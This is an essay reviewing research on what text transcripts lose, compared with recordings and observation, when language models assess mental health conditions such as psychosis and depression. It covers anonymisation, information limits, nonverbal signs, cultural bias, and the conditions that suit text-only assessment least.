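The reasons for using a transcript are mostly practical, since a clinician can hear incoherence without one. Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* that language models work in natural language, as do many assessments and treatments. A model can therefore process a transcript directly. Large amounts of text also already exist, and *Text Psychometrics* lists interview transcripts, health records, survey answers, direct messages and social media as sources.

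Text is easier to anonymise than sound. For the psychosis-risk interviews, editors removed names, dates, contact details and any place smaller than a state, a total of 0.17% of the words. Removing these details from a recording would not anonymise it, because the voice itself identifies the speaker, and disguising the voice would alter the pitch and tone that researchers want to measure.

Transcripts are still sensitive, and researchers disagree about how freely to use them. Lin had to keep the interviews on a local computer. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* avoided commercial models, partly because of the rules on sending mental health data to outside companies, while Chen and colleagues sent transcripts from the same research project to OpenAI's service. Lenz and colleagues had a trained performer play the patients because regulations would have stopped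 them from submitting real patients' interviews to commercial models. Using a performer also let them publish the interviews and be sure that no model had been trained on them.

The strongest practical reason for using text may be that researchers can give many models exactly the same material. Lin's 880 configurations each scored 189 interviews, producing 166,320 scores. At 15 minutes per score, clinicians would need more than 41,000 hours to do the same.

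Screening decisions can depend on how speech is transcribed. Lin found that replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones typically changed 5% of decisions, and 37% in the worst case. Rocca and colleagues raise the broader concern that researchers have tended to choose data and conditions for convenience rather than usefulness. The large number of text-based studies is therefore weak evidence that text is the best source.

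### What a transcript cannot contain

There is a formal limit on what a transcript can reveal. Let D be the diagnosis, R the recording and T the transcript. Mutual information, written I(D; R), is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about D on average, and the usual unit is the bit. Whoever makes the transcript has only the recording to work from, so once we know R, T tells us nothing more about D. It follows that

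I(D; R) = I(D; T) + I(D; R | T)

The last term is the additional information the recording gives about the diagnosis once we have the transcript. It can't be negative, so I(D; T) ≤ I(D; R). This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

In an invented example, 100 people talk to an interviewer and half of them are depressed.

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
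| Says something hopeless | 30 | 10 |
| Doesn't, and speaks slowly | 15 | 10 |
| Doesn't, and speaks at a normal pace | 5 | 30 |

A transcript leaves out the pace of speech, so it merges the last two rows. Uncertainty about the diagnosis starts at 1 bit. The transcript reduces it by 0.12 bits and the recording by 0.23. The best guess is right for 70 people using the transcript and 75 using the recording.

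The inequality doesn't specify how large the gap is in real interviews, and it applies equally to acoustic features, which researchers also compute from the recording. It also assumes an ideal reader. A classifier trained on a hundred people may rely on background noise or the microphone, in which case the recording's extra information lowers its accuracy. Current models are very good at using the information in a transcript, which is why text can match or outperform audio in some comparisons without contradicting the inequality.

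The limit applies only to text transcribed from a recording. Diaries and text messages start out as text, and people may type things that they would never say aloud. A clinician's notes can include observations of the patient that an audio recording would not capture.

### Movement, face and tone

A psychiatric examination includes watching the patient, and Lenz and colleagues measured what a model loses without this. Nine of the 100 symptoms in their rating system depend on observation, including blunted affect (a reduced display of emotion), motor restlessness and mannerisms. GPT-5.1 rated these nine symptoms from transcripts of three interviews and marked 17 of the 27 judgements "not assessable". The clinicians watched video, and "not assessable" was not their most common rating for any of the 27.

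The model got none of the nine right for the schizophrenia interview. Its overall accuracy of 0.60 was still slightly above the clinicians' average of 0.58, so the gap was not visible in the overall scores. The clinicians' low score shows that this interview was hard even with video.

A rating of "not assessable" can be defended as honest and useful, since the clinic learns from it what someone still needs to check. Clinicians tended to make the opposite error, rating symptoms as present or absent when the expert panel thought the interview didn't provide enough information to decide. But the model was too cautious even about symptoms that don't depend on observation, marking 19.4% of them "not assessable", compared with 11.4% for the clinicians.

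Chen and colleagues found that the structured interview improved the model's ratings of symptoms that patients report, but not of those that clinicians observe.

A person's voice can give information about their mental health that their words don't. *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression* (DeSouza, Robin and colleagues, 2021) describes a small study in which people counted aloud. Those with depression paused for longer than healthy volunteers, and their pauses returned to normal when they recovered. A plain transcript of the counting would give no indication of their mood. Larger studies confirmed the longer pauses, though others suggest that they appear only in certain tasks or kinds of depression.

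Transcripts could keep some nonverbal signs. The transcribers of the psychosis-risk interviews noted the time to the second and kept filler words and nonverbal sounds, so a program could work out how fast each person spoke, though it could not recover short pauses or tone of voice. Lenz and colleagues doubt that current models can interpret nonverbal signs reliably even from video. That is a reason to test on transcripts for now, but it doesn't justify leaving nonverbal signs out of the test.

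### People who hide distress or lack words for it

Text can't help much if people keep their distress out of it. DeSouza and colleagues warn that clinicians can miss depression in people over 60 who talk about physical complaints or trouble with thinking but not low mood. A model reading the transcript would have the same problem. In Chen and colleagues' open interviews, the model underestimated anxiety, depression and guilt when patients didn't bring them up.

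Like text, questionnaires and interviews depend on what people disclose. An ordinary evaluation therefore can't detect when a model misses something a person didn't disclose, because the label contains the same error. Only a later event or an observer's report would show the mistake. Researchers could also ask about symptoms directly, which helps people who lack the words to describe them but not people who are hiding them.

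### Different norms of expression

Whether a statement is a sign of illness depends partly on how people around the speaker talk. Experts reviewed the 15 cases where the Llama model's ratings of psychosis risk differed most from the researchers'. In about half, the model had treated ordinary or culturally normal experiences as symptoms. For instance, someone who has been bullied may well be wary of others, and the model could score this as suspiciousness.

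Neuroscience News' *Your Words May Reveal More Than You Think* reports a warning from the psychologist Josh Oltmanns that models trained on internet text could mistake cultural differences in speech for signs of illness. Lawrence and colleagues note that mental health research mostly reflects people who are White, educated, well off and English-speaking. The language models that largely failed for Black Facebook users are evidence of this risk.

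Some evidence points the other way. When Chen and colleagues gave o3-mini 129 transcripts in Spanish, Korean and four other languages, with the instructions still in English, the intraclass correlation for symptom interviews was 0.70, compared with 0.73 in English. In the psychosis-risk study, differences between ethnic groups were mostly small, but differences between sites were larger. The model detected a share of real symptoms that was 38 percentage points lower in Hartford than in Melbourne, with a confidence interval of 11 to 66 points.

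However, a model that agrees with local raters can still be unfair, because it may share their bias if they misjudge people from a particular group. Recordings don't avoid the problem either, since voices also vary with age, sex and medication, as DeSouza and colleagues report.

### Conditions that suit a text-only test least

Catatonia is probably the worst fit for text-based assessment, since people with it may hardly move or speak. Lenz and colleagues single out abnormal movements in catatonic schizophrenia as a symptom that a transcript is not enough to assess, however accurate the model is overall.

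Text captures only some of the "negative" symptoms of psychosis. Poverty of speech shows up in a transcript as short answers, but blunted affect doesn't, because someone can describe a happy event in ordinary words with no expression in their face or voice. A test that covers only hallucinations and delusions will overstate how well text works for assessing schizophrenia as a whole.

Text is least suited to assessing depression when slowing is prominent and the patient says little about mood. DeSouza and colleagues report that clinicians have most consistently heard slow, monotonous speech in melancholic and psychotic depression, two of the more severe forms of the illness. Text is also poorly suited to assessing older patients who talk about aches and forgetfulness.

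Even so, a recording isn't always more useful than a transcript for assessing older people. Longer pauses, more pronouns and simpler sentences occur in Alzheimer's disease as well as depression, so a model that relied on them could confuse the two. In one study that DeSouza and colleagues describe, 18 people with depression, 17 with Alzheimer's and 14 healthy people described a picture. The people with Alzheimer's made more statements that conveyed nothing about the picture, while those with depression were as informative as the healthy group. A transcript is enough to show this difference.
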